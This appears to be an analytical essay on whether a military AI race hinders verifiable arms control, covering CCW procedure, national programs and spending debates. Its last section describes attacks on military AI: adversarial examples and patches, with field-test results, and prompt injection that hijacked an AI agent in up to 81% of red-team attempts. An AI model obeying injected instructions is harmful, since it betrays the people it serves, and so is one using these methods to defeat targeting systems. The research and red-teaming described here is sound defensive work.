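# The military AI race, the exploitation of AI vulnerabilities, and arms-control negotiations

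## Arms races, arms control and military AI: the background

Armed forces are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, headquarters and cyber operations, while diplomats in Geneva discuss whether to limit some of those uses. Does the competition make verifiable limits on military AI less likely, and if so, how? Rivals have signed arms treaties in the middle of a race before, even though a state that is racing presumably does not want to stop. Treaties also fail for reasons unrelated to racing.

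### What military AI includes

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from target recognition and decision support to weapons and cyber operations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) similarly defines it as any AI that national military institutions develop, operate or use. The same model can therefore be military AI or civilian software, depending on who uses it. Defense contractors have already formed partnerships with the leading AI companies to build military applications on those companies' models.

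An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters that it detects. Its software is simple by present standards, but the Harpy meets the definition because it selects its own targets.

Targeting and decision-support tools leave the decision, at least formally, to a person. Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, used image recognition to pick out objects in drone video for human analysts. Fujimoto and Benz describe newer products that automatically assign tasks to drones and propose "kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

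The United States plans to use AI in a command system called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would link sensors and commanders across all the armed services. The plan has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI belongs mainly in the second, where software sorts incoming information faster than a staff could. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network.

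Cyber tools find flaws in software and exploit or repair them. An early one, Mayhem, won a 2016 contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held for programs that could do this with no human help.

These kinds of military AI overlap. When an officer approves each machine-chosen target in a few seconds, a system classed as decision support works almost like an autonomous weapon. The distinction still matters for diplomacy because the Geneva talks concern only autonomous weapons. Even if the talks fully succeeded, the result would not cover most command systems and cyber tools.

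### Arms races and arms control

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up weapons largely in response to one another. If two states arm at the same time mainly because a technology has become cheap or their weapons makers lobby well, they are not in an arms race by this definition. The usual explanation for arms races is the security dilemma, in which a state buys weapons for its own defense, its neighbor sees a threat and buys more, and both end up less safe.

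Arms control means agreed limits between potential enemies on developing, holding or using weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out the classic account of the idea in 1961. They treated arms control as cooperation between states that remain enemies but share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants and in spending less on preparing for it. In game theory terms, war is not zero-sum, because some outcomes are worse for both sides. Suppose each of two states has missiles that could destroy the other's missiles if fired first. In a crisis, each has a reason to fire early, and each would be safer if neither had such missiles. They can see this without liking or trusting each other, though each will want some way of knowing that the other is keeping to the agreement.

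States also negotiate for other reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, distinguishes three of them by what people think causes war. Those who blame militarist interest groups want disarmament, meaning fewer weapons and weaker arms lobbies. Those who blame particular weapons, especially ones that reward striking first, want stability, and Schelling and Halperin are in this group. Those who blame particular countries want advantage, either through limits that bind an aggressive rival more tightly than themselves or through equal limits on a weapon the rival is better at. The Treaty of Versailles's limits on the German army are an example. Governments have often pursued several of these aims in one agreement.

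This makes diplomatic positions hard to interpret. A government may propose a ban because it wants mutual safety or because it sees that the ban would hurt its rival more, and it may reject a ban but still want a different limit.

### Verification and unilateral monitoring

Verification means collecting and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. Some of the evidence can come from unilateral monitoring, in which a state uses means such as satellites and spies to watch a rival without its cooperation. The rest requires the rival's cooperation, usually in allowing inspectors on the ground.

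Satellites were not always enough to verify compliance with arms-control treaties. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off, but an inspector had to bring it to the missile.

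Fujimoto and Benz argue that checks of this sort rest on physical measurements that trained people can repeat against an objective standard, and that nothing similar exists for detecting in advance what harm an AI system might do. Research that tries to read a neural network's workings from the inside has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept. This is a fair description of the software, but it is less clear that it settles the matter for every possible limit, since some limits could apply to things one can count, such as vehicles or computer chips. Inspection also involves a transparency–security trade-off, because information that proves compliance can help a rival attack or outbuild the state that reveals it.

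Confidence-building measures, such as notification or data exchange, are a more modest tool that lowers risk without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz argue strongly for arms control but concede that it may be too early to apply it to AI, and they suggest that states could use these measures in the meantime.

### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons. A conference adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. It had 128 parties in November 2026 (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). They include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel, India and Pakistan, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Iran and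 North Korea are not parties, and Egypt signed in 1981 but has never ratified.

The Convention itself contains general provisions, and the prohibitions are in its five protocols. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins, so the number of parties differs from one protocol to another.

| Protocol | What it covers | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect in the body | 121 |
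| II, as amended in 1996 | Mines and booby traps | 107 |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | Lasers designed to blind permanently | 111 |
| V | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | 99 |

None of the five protocols provides for an inspectorate. A sixth, on autonomous weapons, could also lack one, and its limits would then not be verifiable.

Any party to the CCW may propose a new protocol, according to UNODA. A Group of Governmental Experts has done the preparatory work on autonomous weapons since 2017. All CCW parties belong to this group, unlike groups of the same name elsewhere in the UN, which are small bodies that advise the Secretary-General. UNODA says its meetings are also open to states outside the treaty, international organizations, campaigners and academics. The group met for only ten days in 2025, five in March and five in September. The parties set its task at their annual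 meetings and at the review conferences they hold every five years.

At all of these meetings, the parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection, which is a weaker requirement than unanimity. A state that dislikes half of a text can still let it through and record its complaints in a statement afterwards, but one formal objection stops a decision.

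The consensus rule is a practice that the treaty does not spell out. Article 8 of the Convention requires a conference to adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and the 1980 conference had worked by consensus. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) state only that decisions follow Article 8. Any party can defend the practice by objecting to a change.

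A state that dislikes a proposed limit can try to block it by objecting to the negotiating mandate, the expert group's report, or the finished protocol. If all three are adopted, it can still decline to join. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the review conference of November 2026 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left the instrument's legal status open.

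Ebo and Prizeman see the consensus rule as a trade-off, because it keeps the big military powers in the talks, including those that doubt any new rules are necessary, but slows progress. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), a campaigning document, treats the same rule as the main obstacle to a treaty and urges states to negotiate in a forum that allows votes.

### Three things a race could change

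A verifiable limit on military AI needs states that want it, a way to check compliance and a forum able to adopt it. An arms race could undermine any of the three, and an outside observer could not tell which from the absence of a treaty alone.

An arms race may make states less willing to accept limits. A state that expects to win has little reason to accept a limit, and one that fears falling behind may refuse a limit that would lock in its disadvantage. The best evidence for this effect would be a government that used to support limits, weakened its support after a rival fielded something new, and gave the rival as its reason. A comparison of states at a single point in time is weaker evidence. If the states with large programs oppose a treaty and the states with none support it, the race may be the explanation, but so may the fact that states rarely want to ban weapons they own. Evidence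 against the effect would be a government that rejected binding rules before it had any rival in the field to worry about, or one that races hard and still offers limits that would bind itself.

Verification needs a different test of whether the arms race is to blame. If two friendly countries with no military secrets from each other, such as Norway and Denmark, agreed to limit autonomous weapons and their inspectors still could not tell whether a drone was able to choose its own targets, the difficulty would lie in the technology rather than the race. The race is to blame when a workable method exists but governments refuse it because of what a hostile inspector would learn. The race could also undermine verification by speeding up the technology, so that a state discovers a violation too late to respond before it becomes decisive.

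The consensus rule for adopting texts is older than any competition in AI, so a race cannot have created it, but a race can lead states to object. Moving a text to a forum that votes can help show whether procedure or unwillingness is stopping it. Ebo and Prizeman recount how Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference in March 2013. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The consensus rule had allowed three states to block a treaty that most states supported.

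The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons was adopted by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations, and France said afterwards that it "will not lead to any weapons being dismantled". A vote was enough to adopt the treaty, but it did not make the nuclear-armed states willing to accept it. This seems to me the weak point in the proposal from Human Rights Watch, if the aim is to restrain the states that are building the weapons. Supporters argue that such treaties stigmatize a weapon even among states that stay out, and perhaps they do, but stigma does not place a verified limit on what those states build.

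Proposals can still pass under the consensus rule. In 1995 the CCW parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers, which UNODA cites as a ban that came before anyone had used the weapon. This shows that the forum can act early when no party objects, though one case cannot establish that the absence of an arms race made the difference.

Consensus rules make it hard to infer states' motives from a blocked decision. Ebo and Prizeman point out that states can stay silent when another delegation objects to something they also oppose, so a lone objector may have unseen support. States also sometimes join a consensus while declaring that they do not consider themselves bound by it.

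### The opposite hypothesis

An arms race might instead make limits more likely. It costs money, raises the danger of accidental war, and may bring neither side a lasting lead. Once both sides notice this, each has a reason to negotiate that it lacked when the weapons were few and cheap. In Fujimoto and Benz's account of the Cold War, the two superpowers kept seeking an edge with bigger warheads, more warheads per missile and better defenses, until the resulting instability "initiated the era of arms control". But this is a short summary in a paper about something else, and the sequence alone does not prove the cause. Budgets, domestic politics and better satellites could also have led the two sides to negotiate.

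Evidence for this hypothesis would be rivals themselves offering to limit weapons that they are building and still value, at a time when the costs or dangers have visibly risen. Evidence against it would be agreements that came only after one side had stopped competing, or that covered only weapons no military wanted.

The two hypotheses can both be true, because they may concern different parts of the problem. Very roughly, the chance of a verifiable limit is the chance that the rivals want one, times the chance that they can verify it if they do, times the chance that a forum adopts it if both conditions hold. In an invented example, a race doubles the first chance from 20% to 40% and halves the second from 50% to 25%. Their product stays at 10%, and an observer who counted treaties would conclude that the race had no effect. The factors also depend on each other, since a state that doubts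 it could catch a rival cheating may not want a limit at all. A race that damaged only the means of verification could therefore also make states less willing to sign.

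## What states are building, and whether it is an arms race

The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel all use AI in their armed forces, but outsiders know far more about some of these programs than others. Armies have used AI in combat in Ukraine and Gaza, where journalists could interview the people involved and engineers could take apart captured drones. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and most of what outsiders know about its military AI comes from parades, official papers and procurement notices.

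Announcements are a poor guide to what states have built. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. By the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds.

### Software that helps people choose targets

Much of the AI that armies have used in combat leaves the final decision to a person. Israel's use of it in Gaza is probably the best-known case. The Israeli army has publicly described a system called the Gospel, which recommends targets to intelligence analysts. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. It rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Officers told Abraham that they often spent around 20 seconds on a name before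 approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

In both accounts, a person approved each strike, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But if the officers are right, that person contributed very little to the decision.

The main American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and now combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. People also checked this software's suggestions.

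### Drones, and weapons that choose their own targets

Ukraine and Russia use millions of drones. Ukraine's defense ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025, and Vladimir Putin said Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Few of these were autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on such weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that people still steered most of the drones at the front. The drones also did not work together as swarms.

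AI entered the war in Ukraine mainly to counter jamming. A pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a target and marks it on a screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred meters, even if the enemy jams the radio link. Because the pilot chose the target, a drone with this "terminal guidance" falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The software is cheap. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 each.

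Some Russian drones may go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of a drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets without an operator. That would make it an autonomous weapon. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and wreckage is better evidence of a drone's hardware than of what its software did on a particular flight.

Autonomous weapons with narrower roles are much older. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had air and missile defenses with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s, because incoming missiles can be too fast for a crew to respond to each one. Once sailors switch the mode on, the system detects and shoots at whatever it classifies as a threat. Armies have seldom used these modes in war, and there have been accidents. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Israel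 has also sold the Harop, a successor to the Harpy. Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020, although an operator can control the Harop throughout its attack.

At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed large uncrewed submarines, ground robots and jet drones designed to fly alongside fighters. The display shows that the vehicles exist, but not how many the military has or whether any of them can pick a target.

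### The US plan for an "AI-first" force

The United States has published by far the most detailed plans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), set up seven projects and gave each six months to demonstrate something to a user. In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work that runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A third, GenAI.mil, gives three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial language models.

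Much of the memo concerns speed. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law, and Hegseth counts testing and certification among the possible barriers. The memo's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. The memo is evidence of intent but does not show what has reached fighting units.

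The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is at an earlier stage. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). The project's leaders want to nominate a commander by January 7, 2027 and begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to their November 30 schedule, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission is to bring together the services' scattered drone programs and build cheap uncrewed systems quickly, while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States.

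A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass a law, Hegseth can delegate existing powers, so a version of the command may open on time with less authority than planned. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* that an October 1 memo already ordered the Army to create its own command for autonomous systems.

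The money is even less certain. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) sets out a request for $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in fiscal 2026. Of this, $350 billion depends on Congress passing a separate budget "reconciliation" bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. That $350 billion includes most of the new money for AI and drones.

| Billions of dollars, fiscal 2027 | Total request | Needs a reconciliation bill | Regular budget |
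|---|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command networks | 58.5 | 46.0 | 12.5 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 | 14.8 |
| Defenses against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 | 6.2 |
| Whole department | 1,450 | 350 | 1,100 |

The $46 billion is for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", which the department describes as large-scale AI infrastructure. By late November 2026, the department looked unlikely to get this money. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation and that the final total would be closer to $1 trillion.

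The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into its regular bill, but little of that went to drones. Its summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that took over Replicator. That is a small fraction of the nearly $75 billion requested, though the summary may leave out drone money inside each service's own programs.

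### The case against calling it an arms race

Hegseth's memo refers to "the AI arms race" as a fact, but *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) denies that there is one. It uses a 1979 definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which two or more states must increase military spending abnormally fast and at the same time, because of competition between them and not unrelated domestic pressures. Their foreign and defense policies must also be closely linked, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

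Scharre accepts that the United States and China meet the conditions for an arms race on rivalry and comparable strength, but argues that military spending on AI is too low to call it one. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In the 2025 interview, Scharre rounded this to 1% and added that the Pentagon's real priority, judging by what it buys, was the F-35 fighter.

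Scharre also objects to the word "arms" because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, and most spending on it has no military purpose.

On this view, the rivals are competing over how quickly their militaries adopt AI. Scharre told Rodriguez that American AI companies might lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, while the US military was at least five years behind the companies in using their products. A one-year lead in models does little for a military that takes five years to adopt them. Hegseth's 30-day rule rests on much the same diagnosis, though he and Scharre disagree about what to call the competition.

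Scharre's 1% figure is old, but the 2027 budget allows an update. The full request for AI and command networks is about 4% of the total. Without the reconciliation money, it is about 1.1% of the regular budget, and part of that pays for networks rather than AI. The Senate committee's bill has $14 billion for the F-35 alone. If Congress drops the AI Arsenal, the 1% figure will still be roughly right.

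The pattern is similar for growth in total spending. The department asked for a 44% increase, far above Wallace's threshold. With only the regular budget, the increase would be about 9% before inflation, and if Coons is right there would be almost none. China's official defense budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That is fast but below Wallace's threshold for an arms race, though many analysts think China's true spending is higher than the official figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated much faster growth in 2024 for Russia (38%) and Israel (65%), but both were at war, and most of that money went to things other than AI.

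### Why spending may be the wrong measure

Wallace's test was designed for battleships and missiles, where doubling the spending roughly doubles the force. That relationship does not hold for software, because copying it costs almost nothing once a company has written it. The 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine cost about 0.005% of a year's Pentagon budget, yet they could change what 33,000 drones can do once the enemy jams them. Two states could therefore compete intensely in this field without much change in either budget.

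Military budgets also leave out most of the development cost, because private investors pay it. Hegseth's memo describes the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that investors are putting into American AI as something for the military to draw on. Scharre anticipated this point and replied that counting private money would only weaken the "arms race" label, since companies spend most of it on products that are not weapons. His reply is a good argument against calling the whole AI industry an arms race, but it is less convincing as a way to measure military competition, because a model built to write emails may later help plan an air campaign.

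No one has a reliable figure for what the Pentagon itself spends on AI either. Scharre said the department has no good answer. Part of the reason, according to an article in War on the Rocks, is that emergency spending bills rarely have separate lines for software. Contracts are easier to count. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found 254 Defense Department AI contracts in 2022, 657 in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Their potential value, meaning the most the government might pay under them, rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2024. That growth rate is well above Wallace's threshold, although it starts from a very small base.

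Drone budgets can mislead in the other direction. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the 2027 request for it is as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000%. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request groups all of the department's uncrewed programs under one heading for the first time, which explains much of the increase. A fairer comparison is between the $13.4 billion that the department requested for autonomous systems in 2026 and the $54 billion for 2027, which would be a fourfold increase. If the reconciliation bill fails, the 2027 figure is $14.8 billion, about 10% more than the year before, assuming both years count the same programs.

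The spending test gives no stable result, because American spending on autonomous systems will either quadruple or grow at about the lowest rate Wallace would have called a race, depending on one bill in Congress.

### Who is responding to whom

If an arms race only means that rivals arm largely in response to one another, identifying one requires evidence about their motives but no particular rate of growth.

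The clearest American evidence is the drone program Replicator. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in 2023, she said its purpose was to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and people. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that the drones were meant particularly for the Pacific, and that DAWG essentially absorbed the program. The United States therefore justified Replicator as a response to China's forces, though not to China's AI.

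China's 2019 defense white paper accused the United States of intensifying competition among major powers. It warned of "technology surprise", said the military use of AI was accelerating, and admitted that China's forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military writing on AI, found that Chinese strategists had closely followed American plans for AI.

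Officials who want money have a reason to name a frightening rival whatever their real motive, so their statements about rivals prove less than they seem to. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to justify the whole bill, including spending on fuel and frigates. Politicians also use the race with China in domestic debates. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 for lighter regulation of AI companies on the grounds that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it.

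Some of the official reasons do not involve a rival's program. Hegseth's memo mentions "adversaries" several times but names no country, and it says that commercial innovation in the American private sector fuels the race. When officials presented the drone budget in April 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine, a country the United States was arming. By Wallace's test, these are reasons to doubt the "arms race" label, since the Pentagon would presumably make some of these purchases even if China had no AI program.

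Russia and Ukraine give much better evidence of action and reaction, because changes on one side follow changes on the other within months. Jamming led both to work on terminal guidance. Russian units began flying drones on long fiber-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, and Ukrainian units copied them. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same in 2025. This is an arms race in drones and, increasingly, in the AI that guides them, if the term can apply to states already at war.

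Israel fits the idea of an arms race least well. Hamas and Hezbollah have nothing like its Gospel and Lavender systems, which Israel seems to have built to produce targets faster rather than to match an enemy's software.

The five states are therefore not all in a single arms race, although Russia and Ukraine are in one with each other. The United States and China are competing and watching each other closely, and the American drone program is partly a response to Chinese forces. For military AI as a whole, though, the public evidence does not establish that either country is building largely in response to the other. This matters for arms control because an agreement can remove only the part of a buildup that exists because of the other party. If China accepted a limit, the Pentagon would have less reason to buy thousands of drones for the Pacific, but it would still want better software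 for its analysts and planners.

Scharre thinks a contest that is not an arms race can still be dangerous, and prefers to call it a security dilemma. His example is speed. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel it has to follow, even if it thinks the machines decide badly. Both would then have less control over a war and neither would have gained an advantage, and this could happen without large budgets.

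Scharre also warned in 2021 that merely believing in a race could lead militaries to skimp on testing. His example from an earlier technology was the V-22, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet deadlines, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Hegseth's instruction to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed looks very much like the attitude Scharre had in mind, although it is not evidence that this attitude has yet caused any AI system to fail.

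### What private developers change

In the nuclear arms race, governments paid for the laboratories, ordered the warheads and decided who could know how they worked. But much of the AI that militaries now want started as a commercial product. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic security, argues that profit drives AI innovation and that the leading companies are not building weapons. This is true of their main business but understates their role in supplying militaries. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Annett and Giordano describe a plan to put xAI's model, Grok, on classified and unclassified military networks.

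Other companies specialize in military work. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*, Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, have increased their share of defense revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Like other arms makers, they have a commercial interest in continued demand.

A private supplier can refuse military work, which a government laboratory generally cannot do. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, though in 2025 it dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit over the surveillance of Palestinians. The Pentagon has tried to prevent such refusals. Hegseth's memo requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use", which would leave the limits to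 the law and the department. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Because several companies offer similar models, one company's refusal may delay a military use without preventing it.

Rivals can also draw on the same commercial products. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's main research academy, had adapted a language model from the American company Meta into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. Meta's license prohibited military use, but anyone could download the model, and Meta had little means of enforcing the rule. According to the Ukrainian analysis of the V2U drone, it ran on a small computer made by Nvidia, also an American company.

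A government that wanted to limit military AI would therefore face a choice that nuclear negotiators mostly did not. It could limit only what its armed forces do with AI, but companies would remain free to keep improving models that the forces could adopt within weeks. Or it could limit the models themselves, but that would mean regulating companies whose customers are overwhelmingly civilian and persuading its rival to do the same.

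## How an adversary can make a military AI system fail

An army that relies on AI gives its enemies something new to attack. Counter-AI means measures to deceive, corrupt, disable or steal an adversary's AI systems. An attacker can alter the inputs a system receives, corrupt the data it learns from, steal or copy the model, or break into the ordinary software and networks around it. All of these need an exploit, which is a working method of using a system's flaw to make it fail or obey an attacker. Researchers have found flaws in almost every kind of AI model, but they have turned far fewer of them into exploits that would work in bad weather, with a moving camera and against an enemy that keeps its software secret.

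### Altered inputs

An image classifier can fail on a picture that looks ordinary to a person. Suppose a classifier f takes an image x and returns a label f(x), such as "tank". The attacker looks for the smallest change d that alters the answer:

minimize ‖d‖ subject to f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

Here x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and ‖d‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers call x + d an adversarial example. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on recognizing targets in radar images, uses a closely related version, which fixes ‖d‖ and looks for the d that increases the model's error most.

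Such changes exist because an image has many pixels and each can shift the classifier's output a little. A very simple classifier might multiply each of 100,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Raising every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering every other pixel by the same amount, shifts the total by 10, although no pixel has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size would shift it by only about 0.03, because the effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are more complicated, but they behave much like this over small distances. Training also rewards a network only for right answers on its training examples, so the boundary between "tank" and "truck" may run very close to those examples in directions that nobody tested.

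An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how to change each pixel of an image to mislead it. But on a battlefield, the attacker usually can't edit the pixels in an opponent's camera and has to change the object itself. The usual method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that misleads the software. Matt Turek of DARPA, quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), said that such a patch might make software mistake a tank for a school bus.

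### How well altered inputs work outside the laboratory

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the think tank RAND tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network that sorted tiny photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it five times, each time with different information about the network.

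| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker without direct access to the target model can train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the target. These inputs often fool the target too, because networks trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. But this attack was tested on one simple network, and the attacker could change every pixel.

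The attack was much less effective in the team's outdoor test. The researchers drove a Jeep through scrub and desert, with patches on the vehicle or on the ground beside its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed the patches with full knowledge of three detection models. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches disrupted detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic surveillance distances.

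They also calculated that a patch that worked 99% of the time would still fail to hide a vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, since video has around 30 frames a second. That assumes the frames are independent. A patch that works from one angle would probably work for many frames in a row, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

Newer tests have had more success at short range. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) tested a poster of about 119 by 84 centimeters on a car's roof. The poster cut the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. Strips laid around the car worked best in simulation, but the roof poster was more reliable outdoors. The attacker also had the complete model, and the detector was YOLOv3, which dates from 2018.

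Patches often fail against a detector they were not designed for. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches designed on one pedestrian detector against three newer ones. With the older kinds of patch, the newer detectors still found more than 95% of the people. The paper's own patch cut this to 64% on one detector and 67% on another, a large improvement for the attacker, though both detectors still found most of the people.

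Distance also affects attacks on infrared detectors. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) hid a walking person from a detector at 25 to 45 meters, but the effect weakened at closer range, where the camera captured more detail. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cross that 20-meter range in less than a second. *AdvDyn* (2026) describes a patch that can adapt to a changing background by adjusting how much heat it gives off. The paper presents the patch as a way to protect military equipment, but it reports a demonstration and no military trial.

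Crude methods can work as well as sophisticated attacks, or better. Zhang and colleagues tested software that identifies Mandarin speakers by voice. It was right 82% of the time on clean recordings, 70% under a sophisticated adversarial attack, and 32% when the recording's sampling rate was lowered. People could barely hear small reductions in the sampling rate. In simulated radar images, small metal reflectors placed on vehicles reduced a detector's score from 57% to 32%, but retraining it on images with reflectors raised the score to 56%.

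RAND concluded from these results that attacks meant to hide objects posed less risk to the US military than academic papers implied. That still seems right for long-range surveillance. The conclusion is less reliable for cheap drones that attack from close by, and the study did not test decoys, which are meant to make software detect targets that aren't there.

### Language models and agents

AI systems are easier to attack through the text they read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read, which is called prompt injection. This is most dangerous with agents, because they can act on what they read.

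In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute reported a test of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. A red team, which plays the attacker to find weaknesses, wrote new attacks for this model that succeeded in 81%. In a public competition the same year, people made 1.8 million attempts to subvert 22 agents. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. NIST, the US standards agency that included the institute, argues that tests have to keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defenses.

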